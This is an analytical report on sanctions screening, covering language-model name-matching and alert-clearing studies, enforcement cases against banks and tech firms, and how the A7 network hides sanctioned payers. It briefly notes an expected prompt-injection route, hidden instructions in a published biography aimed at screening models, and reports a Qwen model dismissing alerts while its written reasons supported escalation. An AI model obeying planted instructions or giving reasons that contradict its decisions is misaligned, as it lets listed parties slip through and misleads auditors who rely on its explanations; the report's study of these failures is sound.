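Smith and colleagues rank the matchers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. GPT-4o came first with 99.0 percent, against 91.3 percent for the rules. But F1 counts a miss and a false positive equally, and for a bank a miss can be a sanctions violation. The rules had higher recall than every model except the older Claude 3 Haiku, which beat them by 0.02 points. Their recall was high partly because they used a very low threshold of 0.15, which suits an organization whose analysts review doubtful pairs.

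The differences at the top of the table are small, but Claude Opus 4.5 stood out by accepting almost no false matches while missing 80 true ones in every 1,000. Newer models did not always miss fewer true matches, since both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro missed more than the older GPT-4o.

Most of the models' errors were of two kinds. They rejected true matches whose names appeared in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and they treated small discrepancies, such as a birth date one day off, as proof of two different people. The prompt included an instruction to look for contradictions, which may have encouraged the second kind of error.

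The recall figures are probably too high for people and companies. About 44 percent of the true matches are pairs of linked records, such as those for a politician's term in office. OpenSanctions merges these automatically once an analyst has merged the politician's own records. Smith and colleagues include these pairs in every matcher's score. They acknowledge that the models may have seen some of this public data in training.

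OpenSanctions now uses language models to help merge its own lists. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes one model that judges each pair of records as an analyst would and another that looks for reasons to distrust the decision. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, a string-based score of 0.97 suggested merging the records of two deputy councillors in Austria, but a model identified that they served in different villages, Schlins and Schruns. The models also make odd mistakes, and some had trouble accounting for a defence minister later becoming prime minister. A wrong rejection that isn't caught leaves a duplicate in OpenSanctions' database, but the same mistake at a bank could let a payment through.

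### Names in other scripts

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) investigated why models reject true matches in some scripts. The researchers collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and wrote each name in both the Latin alphabet and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They then asked models whether the two names belonged to one person.

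With questions in Marathi, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1 percent of the true pairs when both names were in Latin letters but 8.5 percent when both were in Devanagari. It rejected nearly all the false pairs in both cases. With one name in each script, it recognized 29 to 35 percent of the true pairs. In a smaller test with Malayalam, a script from southern India, it recognized 5.3 percent. Even the Latin score is low because spelling often helps little, and the model has to know that a pseudonym and a birth name belong to the same person.

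Much of the gap came from the model's threshold for answering yes. The researchers compared its internal scores for yes and no, and found that the yes score was usually higher relative to the no score for true pairs than for false ones, even when the model answered no to both. They then added a constant to the yes score, which works like lowering a screening threshold. On 120 Devanagari pairs reserved for testing, this raised the share of true pairs recognized from 6 to 81 percent and the share of false pairs accepted from 1 to 5 percent.

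A bank could make this correction if it could access the model's internal scores, for example by running an open model itself. Asking a model for a written score from 0 to 100 may not work as well, since those scores clustered at the extremes in the Federal Reserve test. The right correction also differs between models. Google's smaller Gemma-2-2b recognized 92 percent of the true Devanagari pairs under Marathi questions but also accepted 75 percent of the false ones. Gopal and colleagues tested only five open models with at most 24 billion parameters, so the newest large models may not have the same gap.

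Training on local names can help. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform that must verify users' identities. The model first learned to split Indian names into first, middle and last parts, and then to judge whether two names matched. On 50,000 real pairs, it had a recall of 98.9 percent and a precision of 99.95 percent. GPT-4o, with examples in its prompt but no extra training, had 92.1 and 90.1 percent, and edit distance had 70.2 and 75.1 percent. The trained model still rejected some true matches, such as Saurabh and Sorab. The test didn't involve sanctions lists. The reported rates also imply that about four in five pairs were true matches, so the model's precision would be far lower in a bank's alert queue, where true matches are much rarer.

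### Clearing alerts

The pairs in an alert queue already look alike, but nearly all are false matches. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used such a queue from the payment service TikTok Pay. It held 11,846 real cases where a user resembled someone on a watchlist, and 156 were true matches.

GPT-4o on its own caught 110 of the 156 true matches and wrongly matched about 4,000 innocent users. He and colleagues then built an agent on GPT-4o that could ask compliance staff questions and store the answers for later cases. With up to 1,000 questions, the agent caught 139 true matches and wrongly matched about 2,300 innocent users. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions and caught 147. Human reviewers took about 12 minutes per case, while the agent took 14 seconds with the 1,000-question limit. The comparison gives the humans a perfect score, probably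 because their decisions were used as the correct answers.

GPT-4o missed 9 true matches per 1,000 in the OpenSanctions data and 295 per 1,000 at TikTok Pay. The two tests used different records, prompts and labels, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The TikTok Pay result is more relevant to a company that wants a model to clear alerts, because it comes from a real queue.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports a more controlled test of the same job. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, took 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU lists and generated 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, some with names as a Turkish bank might record them, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Half had a birth date that matched the list, and half were meant to have a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 were innocent.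 They included people with a listed name but a birth date at least five years off, and people with a listed person's birth date but a different, similar-looking family name.

A string search raised the alerts. Three open models then applied a 291-word policy to each one. The policy allowed them to dismiss an alert only if the birth date conflicted with every listed date or the name was truly different. Under the policy, small date differences and differences in spelling, transliteration or word order did not justify dismissal. For comparison, a simple rule dismissed an alert only when the birth dates conflicted. The table leaves out customers affected by a data error.

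| Method | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people dismissed, of 1,097 | Wrongly found a date conflict | Wrongly found a different name | Dismissed against its own findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

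The models saved work because they could compare names. The date rule escalated every innocent customer who shared a birth date with a listed person, while gemma-4-31b cleared nearly all of these customers based on their family names. But the models also dismissed 1.5 to 2.2 percent of the listed people who had raised an alert.

#### The data error behind the safety result

Huyut registered a safety test before the experiment. A model would pass if its miss rate was less than 2 percentage points above the date rule's, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. All three models passed, but only because of a fault in the synthetic customers.

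To create small date discrepancies, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day. If that produced day 0 or a day after the 28th, it used the 18th instead. For someone listed as born on the 30th, the 18th is a real conflict under the policy. The fault affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert. The date rule dismissed those 20, as the policy required, and the scoring counted them as misses. The rule had made no mistakes, but it appeared to miss 1.8 percent of listed people, about as many as the models. The models got credit whenever they escalated someone they should have dismissed under the policy.

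Without these customers, the rule missed nobody. The models' miss rates were 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than the rule's, with upper bounds of 2.5 to 3.2 points, so no model passed. Huyut found the fault by tracing each of the rule's misses, since the rule should not have had any. The same fault had affected two customers in a pilot, but nobody investigated it then.

The faulty records do not affect the reduction in workload or the finding that the models described the date comparison correctly in 98.3 to 98.5 percent of alerts. That accuracy is good for a language model, but a few lines of code can compare dates without error.

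#### How the models went wrong

Each model had its own typical error. The DeepSeek model mostly erred by treating small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy said they were not. Smith and colleagues had seen the same mistake in other models. The Gemma model mostly erred by treating reordered or mistyped names as different names.

The Qwen model's errors are harder for a bank to notice. In 17 of its 24 misses, it wrote that the name was a variant and the date was compatible, but still dismissed the alert. An auditor who read only the model's reasons would find a correct analysis in all 17.

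Huyut suggests a hybrid in which code compares dates and the model judges only the name. A further check would catch any dismissal that contradicts the model's own findings. If these two checks had worked perfectly on the misses in the table, 3 would have remained for DeepSeek, 1 for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. But nobody has tested the hybrid, and changing the prompt could produce new errors. The remaining misses would all be dismissals, so human reviewers should sample dismissals. EU rules that apply from July 2027 will also require meaningful human intervention in some automated customer decisions.

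Real alerts will often be harder to clear than those in the test, where almost every innocent customer had a clear ground for dismissal. A real customer's file may lack a birth date, and companies don't have one. But the three models were of moderate size and ran with their reasoning turned off, so stronger models might miss fewer people.

Banks can also use models to gather evidence and leave the decision to a person. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents have halved the time it needs to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Full investigations remain difficult for models. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports a test of 14 models on anti-money-laundering investigations in which the best passed 43 percent.

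### Finding the candidates

In Huyut's experiment, the string search missed far more listed people than the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, while each model dismissed the alerts for 17 to 24. At a threshold of 85, the search found every exact name, listed alias and reordered name, but only 69 percent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names and 90.5 percent of Cyrillic names written the Turkish way.

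A second search used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from each name so that similar names are close together. A computer can store the embeddings for the whole list and compare them quickly, which avoids the slow pair-by-pair prompts. Adding this search raised recall to 74 percent for the Arabic-origin names and 96 percent for the Cyrillic ones. It also increased alerts by 27 percent, from 5,823 to 7,383.

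The extra alerts help only if the next step can separate true matches from false ones. The rule used in this part of the experiment also dismissed names with low string scores, so it discarded many of the Turkish spellings that only the embeddings had found. The language models could recognize some of those spellings as the same name.

Searching by name works even less well for linking companies with a common owner, which matters because of OFAC's 50 percent rule. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, used US federal contract records in which suppliers name their ultimate parent company. Heico Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC, for instance, but nothing in their names reveals it. Gupta tried seven ways of finding candidate pairs, including embeddings and shared addresses. When a subsidiary and its parent had no distinctive word in common, all seven together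 found only 6.8 percent of the links. A better model for judging pairs would not have helped with the other 93.2 percent, because it would never have received them.

### Which jobs to give a model

The evidence best supports using a language model to judge name pairs that a search has already found. String scores do worst at this step, and a person can still review any pair the model is unsure about. To find candidates, a company should keep the string search and add embeddings and local spelling variants, because neither the model nor a reviewer will see a candidate that the search misses.

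The case for letting a model clear alerts on its own is much weaker. It saves reviewers time, but a model that dismisses 2 percent of listed people makes errors that a simple date rule avoids, and the only test here on a real alert queue had far worse results. A deployer that accepts this risk should at least compare dates in code and have people check a sample of the dismissals.

These results apply to parties who are not trying to fool the model, since none of the studies tested a listed party that was actively disguising itself. Smith and colleagues explicitly exclude evasion from their benchmark. The real matches at TikTok Pay may include people who altered their details, but the results don't separate them out.

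Language models may also give parties trying to evade screening a new way to do so. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually publish an official biography containing hidden instructions for the models that read it. String comparison would be unaffected because it cannot follow instructions.

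## Why did firms that screened their payments still pay blocked parties?

In the best-documented cases, the firms' screening software was running when the payments went out. Some firms compared their customers with an old or incomplete list. Some had an address or an owner's name that would have identified the blocked party, but never checked it. Others received a correct alert but dismissed it or left it in a queue. Poor name matching, which regulators test for, explains only some of the violations.

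### Bank of America's payment router

In October 2026, Bank of America agreed to pay OFAC $11,662,930 to settle 475 apparent violations, OFAC's term for violations settled without a formal finding. The U.S. Treasury announced the settlement together with a far larger penalty for failures in the bank's anti-money-laundering program. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a blog post on the settlement, describes each fault behind the violations. The last count in the table is 475 minus the other counts.

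| Fault | Transactions | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to or through blocked banks | 403 | $14,340,100 | February 2022 to March 2025 |
| Exact customer matches ranked low or medium | 31 | $56,258 | September 2021 to February 2024 |
| Vendor's list file out of date | 6 | $100,828 | May to June 2023 |
| Bank's own list update failed | 26 | $146,543 | February 7, 2025 |
| Alert on a business owner dismissed | 6 | $340 | May 2023 to July 2024 |
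| Restricted funds moved to a new account | 3 | $189,869 | April 2025 |

Payments involving blocked banks made up 85 percent of the violations and 97 percent of the money. They began after the bank automated its choice of correspondent banks for cross-border payments in May 2021 to improve efficiency. Software picked the intermediaries for each payment from an outside vendor's routing directory. Employees sometimes entered a route by hand, and customers could name intermediary banks. The bank screened each payment after it had the full details.

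A bank that OFAC blocks can still operate and have valid codes, so it can easily stay in a directory meant for routing payments. In March 2022, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Bank of America learned that its directory included blocked banks. The router could therefore send a lawful payment between two lawful parties through a blocked bank. Of the 35 blocked banks involved, 32 were under the Russia sanctions, two under the Belarus sanctions and one under an order aimed at parts of Iran's economy.

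Bank of America was screening these payments, but some went out after OFAC had blocked another bank and before Bank of America had updated its filter. In other cases the software raised an alert, but an analyst on the screening or payments team mistook it for a false positive and approved the payment. Other alerts never reached an analyst because a suppression rule automatically released any alert that exactly matched the criteria of one an analyst had already cleared.

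Banks use such rules because nearly every alert is false. If a customer pays the same innocent Li Wei every month, investigating him each time wastes time. But the rule also repeats an analyst's mistakes. Suppose a router proposes the same blocked bank for 50 payments, and analysts wrongly clear 2 percent of true alerts. If someone reviews every alert, one payment gets through on average. If the first wrong clearance also releases every later payment, the average rises to about 19. Bank of America's 403 payments averaged more than 11 per blocked bank, so the same banks came up repeatedly, though Mr. Sanctions doesn't divide the payments among the three causes.

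A more reliable fix is to stop the router from proposing blocked banks. Bank of America began automatically removing them from the directory in January 2023, ten months after it learned of the problem. But the 403 payments continued until March 2025, so some apparently went out after the fix, possibly because cleaning the directory doesn't affect routes that employees enter or customers choose.

The bank was also slow to find out how many such payments it had already sent. It told OFAC more than once that it was investigating, but it ran only one narrow lookback. It did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC subpoenaed information about its lookbacks in January 2025, almost three years after it first knew about the blocked banks.

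### Correct alerts that nobody reviewed in time

Bank of America's customer screening system raised an alert when a customer's name and date of birth both exactly matched a blocked person's, but it ranked the alert as low or medium priority. Reviewers got to these alerts late, and meanwhile three blocked people made 31 transactions through their bank or credit card accounts. The bank corrected the ranking in February 2024, six months after it first identified the issue.

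The customer could still use the account until someone read the alert. A regulator's test with planted names could easily miss this fault, because the software did raise the alert.

A backlog caused a similar delay with a business account at Bank of America. In May 2023, an analyst mistakenly dismissed an alert about a person whom OFAC had recently designated under the Russia sanctions. The alert identified this person as the owner of one of the bank's business customers. OFAC's rules therefore blocked that company as well, but the bank did not restrict its account. In September 2023, the bank screened the account again while moving to a new screening platform. Rescreening every customer record produced more alerts than the bank was prepared to handle, and nobody recognized the problem until about July 2024. The business made only six transactions in that time, worth $340 in total, but the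 same backlog could have delayed action on a much larger account.

Staff also made a mistake after the bank had correctly restricted accounts. In April 2025, the bank restricted two business accounts because OFAC had designated someone authorized to sign for them. About a week later, the owner, that person's adult child, asked to close the accounts and move the money to an unrestricted one. Anti-money-laundering staff misunderstood the rules and approved the request, and branch staff moved $189,869. Sanctions staff caught the error before the owner could use the money.

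### Lists that stopped updating

Bank of America also screened payments against an outdated list. From May 24 to June 28, 2023, a vendor's error left OFAC's changes to the SDN List out of the bank's screening file, and the bank processed six payments for newly designated entities. Another US bank blocked one of these payments further along its route, but Bank of America did not discover the vendor's error until about a month later.

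One day in February 2025, technical problems in the bank's own systems kept the previous day's designations out of the file. That day alone, the bank processed 26 transactions for a ship management company that OFAC had designated under its terrorism sanctions. The update was not fully active until February 12. This time the bank ran a lookback and self-reported the transactions to OFAC.

Screening software with an old list still raises alerts for the names on that list, so reviewers see nothing unusual. Detecting the fault takes a separate check, such as comparing the number of entries in the file with the number on OFAC's published list, or searching for a name that OFAC added that morning.

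Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, used an incomplete list for much longer. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling found in January 2023 that since 2017 its automated system had screened customers against only "a fraction of the names" on the UK's sanctions list. Over that period, its customer base grew from about 43,000 to about 3.6 million. Incoming cross-border payments rose from 385 in 2017 to more than a million in 2023.

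A fault like Starling's can look like good performance. A system that loads only a tenth of a list will raise far fewer alerts, and a bank may conclude that it has few risky customers. Starling's own review found that the bank lacked management information on how many alerts there were and how that number changed over time. It also found problems with how the bank tested and calibrated its screening. A review by Starling's compliance and risk functions, quoted by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, found that the bank's leadership had a "capability gap" in understanding sanctions requirements.

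Starling had a similar problem with a list of its own. In 2022, a control meant to keep out former customers had not updated correctly, so 294 people whose accounts Starling had closed over financial crime concerns were able to open new ones. The bank had filed suspicious activity reports on 161 of them.

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for weak controls and for opening 54,359 accounts in breach of a requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers. The fine is a poor measure of the harm from the incomplete list because it also covered those accounts and was not based on a count of payments to sanctioned people.

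A list can also have every name and still lack the details needed to match a payment. Mondaq's *Financial Institution Settles OFAC Charges for Ukraine Sanctions Violations* describes a firm that processed 61 payments to accounts at a listed Ukrainian bank after leaving some of the bank's identifier codes out of its screening tools. Payment messages identify banks by these codes, so a screen that relies on them needs all of a listed bank's codes as well as its name.

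### One company name, written two ways

Apple missed a listed company because of a small formatting difference and because nobody checked the other details. Apple had an agreement with SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through its App Store. On February 24, 2015, OFAC added SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, to the SDN List as drug traffickers. Apple screened its developers against the new names the same day, but its tool found no match.

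According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later blamed the difference between "SIS DOO" in its own records and "SIS d.o.o." on the list. "d.o.o." is a standard Slovenian suffix for a limited liability company. A case-sensitive edit-distance comparison of the two names gives a score of 40 out of 100. Ignoring case raises the score to 70, still below a typical threshold. Removing the periods as well makes the names identical.

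Apple could have found SIS without better name matching, though, because it had the company's address, which matched the one OFAC had published. It also had the full name of Stjepanovic, who was listed as an administrator of the developer account. Apple screened "developers" but not every other person named in an account, so it never compared his name with the list.

The missed match also allowed SIS to transfer its apps to two other companies. In April 2015, Apple facilitated the transfer of some of the apps to a company incorporated several days after the designation. That September, SIS transferred the rest to another company, whose owner took over the SIS account and replaced its bank details with his own. Apple's staff did not oversee these changes, and Apple did no further screening. A single check when the relationship began, or even on the day of the designation, would not have covered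 the new payees.

Apple improved its tool and identified SIS as a potential match in February 2017. It immediately stopped paying the SIS account, but for several more months kept paying the company that had received the first group of apps. In all, Apple made 47 payments associated with the blocked apps. It settled for $466,912 and changed its tool to allow for capital letters, spelling variations and local company suffixes. It also began screening the people and banks that receive developers' money.

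### A passport with a different spelling

In February 2023, Bank of Scotland missed a listed customer who had opened an account with a genuine British passport. K&L Gates' *OFSI Fines the Bank of Scotland for Sanctions Breach* (2026) describes him as a former Russian politician, listed since 2020 for his role in destabilizing Ukraine. He opened the account on February 6 at Halifax, the bank's trading division, which processed 24 payments into and out of it between February 8 and 24. Solicitor News' *£160,000 sanctions fine issued after screening failures at major UK bank* breaks these down into four credits totaling £76,000 and 20 debits totaling £1,383.39.

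The passport and the UK list used different Latin spellings of the same Russian name, and the passport omitted his middle name, according to MPA's *Russian sanctions breach costs Bank of Scotland £160,000*. The omission could matter far more than the spelling. For example, the invented names Sergei Morozov and Sergey Morozov differ by one letter and score 93 out of 100 for similarity by edit distance. If only the first record includes the middle name Andreevich, the score drops to 52.

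A method that tolerates missing words would recover most of that loss but would also match many more innocent people named Sergei Morozov. A bank can limit the extra false positives by checking the date of birth, which every British passport shows.

The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the UK Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions, fined the bank £160,000. Duane Morris' *United Kingdom* reports that one of OFSI's complaints was that the screening tool could not adequately match names across such variations. The bank later flagged the customer as a sanctioned person through another check, according to MPA. Different spellings of Russian names are common enough that OFSI could reasonably expect a bank to allow for them, especially a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine.

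### Addresses that should have raised an alert

OFAC (2020) found that between 2011 and 2018 Amazon accepted orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from people at the foreign missions of sanctioned countries, and from people on the SDN List. Disguised names had little to do with these failures. The orders were mostly for low-value consumer goods and totaled about $269,000. Amazon settled for $134,523.

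Its software did not flag an order to "Yalta, Krimea". Fuzzy matching might have caught "Krimea", although it scores 83 against "Crimea" by edit distance, below a threshold of 85. Fuzzy matching could not link "Yalta" to "Crimea", because the words are too different. The software would need a list of the places in each sanctioned region.

Amazon also shipped orders to Iranian embassies without flagging them, including orders for personal security products sent to the embassies in Tokyo and Brussels. A check of the destination country alone would have found only Japan or Belgium, because the line identifying the recipient as an Iranian embassy was elsewhere in the address.

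In several hundred other cases, Amazon's system did not flag the correctly spelled names and addresses of listed people. OFAC attributes the violations mainly to screening that did not fully analyze the customer and transaction data relevant to sanctions. Lowering the match threshold can't help with a field that the software never compares with the list.

Swedbank Latvia had similar information and also failed to use it. According to JD Supra's *Swedbank Latvia Settles with OFAC*, the bank held addresses and telephone numbers showing that a customer's companies were physically in Crimea. It asked a US correspondent bank for more information about the companies' payments but received none. The customer falsely assured Swedbank Latvia that the payments did not involve Crimea. The bank relied on that assurance instead of checking its own files, and sent the payments through a different US correspondent,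 which processed them.

Amazon's case also included a reporting failure. OFAC had issued a general license, a standing permission that covers anyone who meets its terms, for winding down business in Crimea. Users had to report their transactions within ten days of finishing. Amazon reported 245 transactions on time but not another 362, so it lost its authorization for those 362 and they became apparent violations. An automated check that marks a payment as licensed would also need to track such conditions after the money has moved.

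### The same faults by stage

The table sorts the faults by the stage of screening at which they occurred. It includes an earlier Bank of America case, described in OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014), in which the bank's tool could not find potential matches to listed people with multiple or multi-part last names.

| Stage | Fault | Firm | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | New designations reached the filter late | Bank of America | Some of the 403 payments involving blocked banks, plus 32 others |
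| List | System loaded only part of the list | Starling | 2017 to January 2023 |
| List | Tool lacked some of a listed bank's codes | Unnamed financial institution | 61 payments |
| Data | Routing directory contained blocked banks | Bank of America | 403 payments |
| Data | Firm had revealing addresses but did not use them | Apple, Amazon, Swedbank Latvia | Two years at Apple, up to seven at Amazon |
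| Matching | Tool missed a different form of the name | Apple, Bank of Scotland | 47 and 24 payments |
| Matching | Tool missed multi-part last names | Bank of America | Known in 2006, fixed in 2009 |
| Review | Analysts cleared true alerts, and a rule repeated some clearances | Bank of America | Some of the 403 payments |
| Review | Exact matches had low or medium priority | Bank of America | 31 transactions |
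| Scope | Firm did not screen an account administrator or new payees | Apple | Two years |
| Follow-up | Bank ran only a narrow lookback | Bank of America | Full extent unknown for almost three years |
| Follow-up | Rescreening produced a backlog | Bank of America | About ten months |
| Follow-up | Firm missed a reporting deadline | Amazon | 362 transactions |

Three firms had faults in their screening lists, with different causes that included a vendor's error, an internal technical failure and missing bank codes. Three firms also had addresses that they did not use in screening. Apple, Bank of Scotland and the wholesale bank in the FCA's 2026 report missed names because of differences that software could have allowed for. The wholesale bank's filter needed ships' names in a particular format. Among these firms, only Bank of America had the suppression rule and the misranked exact matches,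 although many banks suppress repeated alerts.

The most troubling repeated failure is slow follow-up, because it happened twice at the same bank. In the earlier case, at least one compliance official knew about the problem with last names by October 2006, but the bank did not fix it until February 2009. It paid $16,562,700 to settle 213 apparent violations, including 208 transactions worth only about $91,192. In 2022, the bank found blocked banks in its routing directory and again took years to determine the extent of the damage. In December 2024, the OCC, a federal bank regulator, ordered the bank to correct deficiencies in its sanctions and anti-money-laundering programs (OCC, 2024).

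### Which faults an AI agent would inherit

Like Bank of America's router, an AI agent that picks its own payees draws on sources compiled without sanctions in mind. The router used a vendor's directory, and an agent uses search results, online marketplaces and sellers' websites. If those sources include a blocked distributor with good prices, the agent may choose it repeatedly, so even a small weakness in the check could lead to many prohibited payments.

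Stored clearances are also a risk for agents. Like a suppression rule, an agent that remembers which sellers it has approved saves time but repeats any wrong approval. The experimental agent at TikTok Pay improved by storing compliance staff's answers for later cases, so a wrong answer could have affected those cases too. An approval also goes out of date when OFAC adds the seller to its list.

The agent needs a current sanctions list from outside the model, because the model's knowledge of sanctions comes from training data that may be months old. A deployer that buys list data from a vendor also gets the vendor's errors, and a small company may have nobody who would notice that the list had stopped being updated.

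Too narrow a scope may be the easiest fault to repeat. An agent often sees a seller's trading name first, while the legal name, the owners and the holder of the bank account appear elsewhere or not at all. If the agent screens only the trading name, it makes the same mistake Apple made with Stjepanovic. It can make Apple's other mistake if an approved seller sends new bank details and the agent pays the new account without another check.

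Agents are less likely to have some of the other faults. A language model can easily recognize that "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." are the same company, or that Yalta is in Crimea, as long as the deployer's system gives it the fields that contain those names. The Ohio machine shop doesn't have millions of customer records to rescreen, so it would not face a backlog like Bank of America's, but a platform that runs purchasing agents for thousands of companies might.

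A lookback could be harder for an agent's deployer than for a bank. Banks keep detailed records of each payment and customer, but an agent may buy from a seller once and record only a shop name and an amount. If the deployer later found that its list had been out of date for five weeks, it could not tell from those records alone which sellers were blocked.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

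The few published penalties cover only violations that someone detected and a regulator chose to pursue. OFAC's list shows 16 penalties and settlements for 2020, worth about $23.6 million. In the UK, a March 2026 penalty against an Irish subsidiary of Apple was only the fifteenth time OFSI had used its power to fine, according to Steptoe's *OFSI Makes First Use of New Settlement Mechanism*. Crowell & Moring's *OFSI Imposes £390,000 Penalty on Apple Subsidiary for Russian Sanctions Breaches* (2026) reports that the subsidiary had made two payments totaling about £635,000 to a sanctioned Russian app developer.

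Many cases become public because the firm reported itself. Apple disclosed the SIS violations, and Amazon and Bank of Scotland's parent company also came forward. Regulators reward self-reporting. Bank of Scotland's fine would have been £320,000 without prompt disclosure, according to WilmerHale's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026). OFAC has set up an online system to encourage self-reporting, Compliance Week reports. The published cases may therefore overrepresent firms with enough compliance staff to find their own mistakes.

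Without such a report, many violations can stay hidden. Bank of America voluntarily disclosed only 62 of its 475 apparent violations, and it learned the full extent of its routing problem only after OFAC subpoenaed it. A bank that used the same directory but received no subpoena might still be unaware of the problem.

Calculating recall, the share of listed parties that screening catches, requires the number caught as well as the number missed, so even a complete count of violations would not be enough. OFAC reports that Amazon missed several hundred correctly spelled names and addresses, but not how many listed people it stopped. The missed orders were a tiny share of the billions of transactions Amazon processes each year, but that share is weak evidence of how well it screened the few customers who were on the list.

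The number of violations a fault caused is also a poor measure of how common or serious the fault is. One contaminated directory produced 403 violations because the router used it repeatedly, while a wrongly dismissed alert on a business owner produced six because the business hardly used its account. If that business had been a busy exporter, the same mistake could have accounted for most of the violations in the settlement.

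The cases also provide little evidence about well-hidden parties. Most of the blocked people and companies used their own names or addresses, which let firms or regulators identify them later. A firm that pays a front company may never learn who owns it, so it has nothing to report. Apple's own records showed where the apps had come from, which exposed its payments to the company formed days after SIS was designated.

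## How do blocked parties trade through intermediaries that no list names?

Blocked parties trade through companies they own, relatives who invest for them, and payment networks that act for them under other names. If none of those names is on a sanctions list, name matching cannot find them at any threshold. Paying such an intermediary may still be illegal, because OFAC's rules also block companies that blocked persons own. The payer therefore has to find out who owns the counterparty, but good evidence of ownership is hard to get during a single purchase.

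### How ownership spreads a block

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. Since August 2014, OFAC has added together the stakes of different blocked persons.

To apply the rule, a screener first adds up the listed persons' direct stakes in each company. If the total reaches 50 percent, the screener treats that company as blocked and counts its stakes in other companies in full. The screener repeats this until no further company reaches 50 percent. In the table, A and B are listed persons.

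| Who owns the company | Blocked stakes | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B own 25% each | 25 + 25 = 50% | Yes |
| A owns 10%, and a company that A half owns holds 40% | 10 + 40 = 50% | Yes |
| A owns 49% | 49% | No |
| Two companies own 50% each, and A owns 25% of both | 0% | No |
| A half owns a company that half owns a second company, which half owns this one | 50% | Yes |

The calculation counts a blocked company's whole stake, so the total can exceed the blocked person's economic share. In the second row, A's share of the profits is only 30 percent, with 10 percent held directly and 20 percent through the company in the middle. But that company is itself blocked, so its full 40 percent counts. In the last row, the company is blocked even though A's economic share is 12.5 percent, while a company in which A owns 49 percent is not blocked.

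If a blocked person sells enough shares to cut a 50 percent stake in a company to 49 percent, the company is no longer automatically blocked, and neither are the subsidiaries that were blocked only through it. OFAC advises caution with companies just below 50 percent, since it may list them later. It also warns that a blocked person may not sign a contract with a US company, even on behalf of a company that isn't blocked.

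Control alone does not trigger the US rule, but it can trigger the British and European ones. Under the UK's 2019 Russia regulations, a listed person owns or controls a company if they hold more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, or have the right to appoint most of its board. They also control it if one could reasonably expect them to be able to direct its affairs as they wish in most cases, "by whatever means". A stake of exactly 50 percent is too small for the UK's ownership test, but someone with 49 percent, or no shares at all, can meet the control test. OFSI, the UK sanctions office, does not normally add together the stakes of unrelated listed persons unless they act jointly. The company owned by A and B in the first row could therefore be blocked in the United States but not in Britain.

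The EU Council's best-practice guidance, revised in July 2024, is closer to OFAC's on ownership. Its threshold is 50 percent or more, counting the combined stakes of several listed persons. Like the UK, the EU also has a separate control test, based on signs such as the power to appoint the board or to use the company's assets as one's own.

Software can add up ownership stakes, but deciding who controls a company takes judgment, and judges have disagreed about it. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal in London remarked that President Putin could be said to control every company in Russia. Weeks later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, a High Court judge rejected that broad reading and looked for influence that someone already exercises over a company rather than influence they could acquire.

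### The A7 network

A7 is a Russian payment business that specializes in keeping its customers out of the payment record. Ilan Shor, a Moldovan-Russian oligarch convicted of fraud, set it up in 2024 with backing from the sanctioned state bank PSB and a state development corporation. It uses "sub-agents", shell companies registered around the world but run from inside Russia. According to MLex's *A7 Network uses 'constellation' of sub-agents to access financial system, US says*, the US Treasury counts hundreds of these sub-agents, which let A7 use the financial system without a sanctioned customer appearing in the payment chain.

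The National Crime Agency's *A7 Sanctions Evasion Mechanism* (2026), a warning from British police to the private sector, describes how a payment works:

1. A customer in Russia buys a promissory note from A7. The note serves as credit for a purchase abroad.
2. A7 already has money outside Russia, in the sub-agents' local bank accounts.
3. When the customer redeems the note, a sub-agent pays the foreign supplier from one of those accounts. No bank transfer leaves Russia.
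4. A7 issues a false invoice to explain the payment.

Suppose the Ohio machine shop sells a used lathe and a trading company in Asia pays for it. The shop's bank sees that the payer is the trading company, the sender is an ordinary local bank and the invoice is for industrial goods. Neither name is on a list, so the software correctly reports no match. The Russian factory getting the lathe does not appear in any field the bank could screen.

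A7 also prepares for checks that go beyond name matching. It sets up websites and email addresses for the sub-agents, and its staff use virtual private networks to appear to be in the same country as the bank they are dealing with. A bank that asks a sub-agent for more information may therefore get a prompt and plausible answer from someone in Russia.

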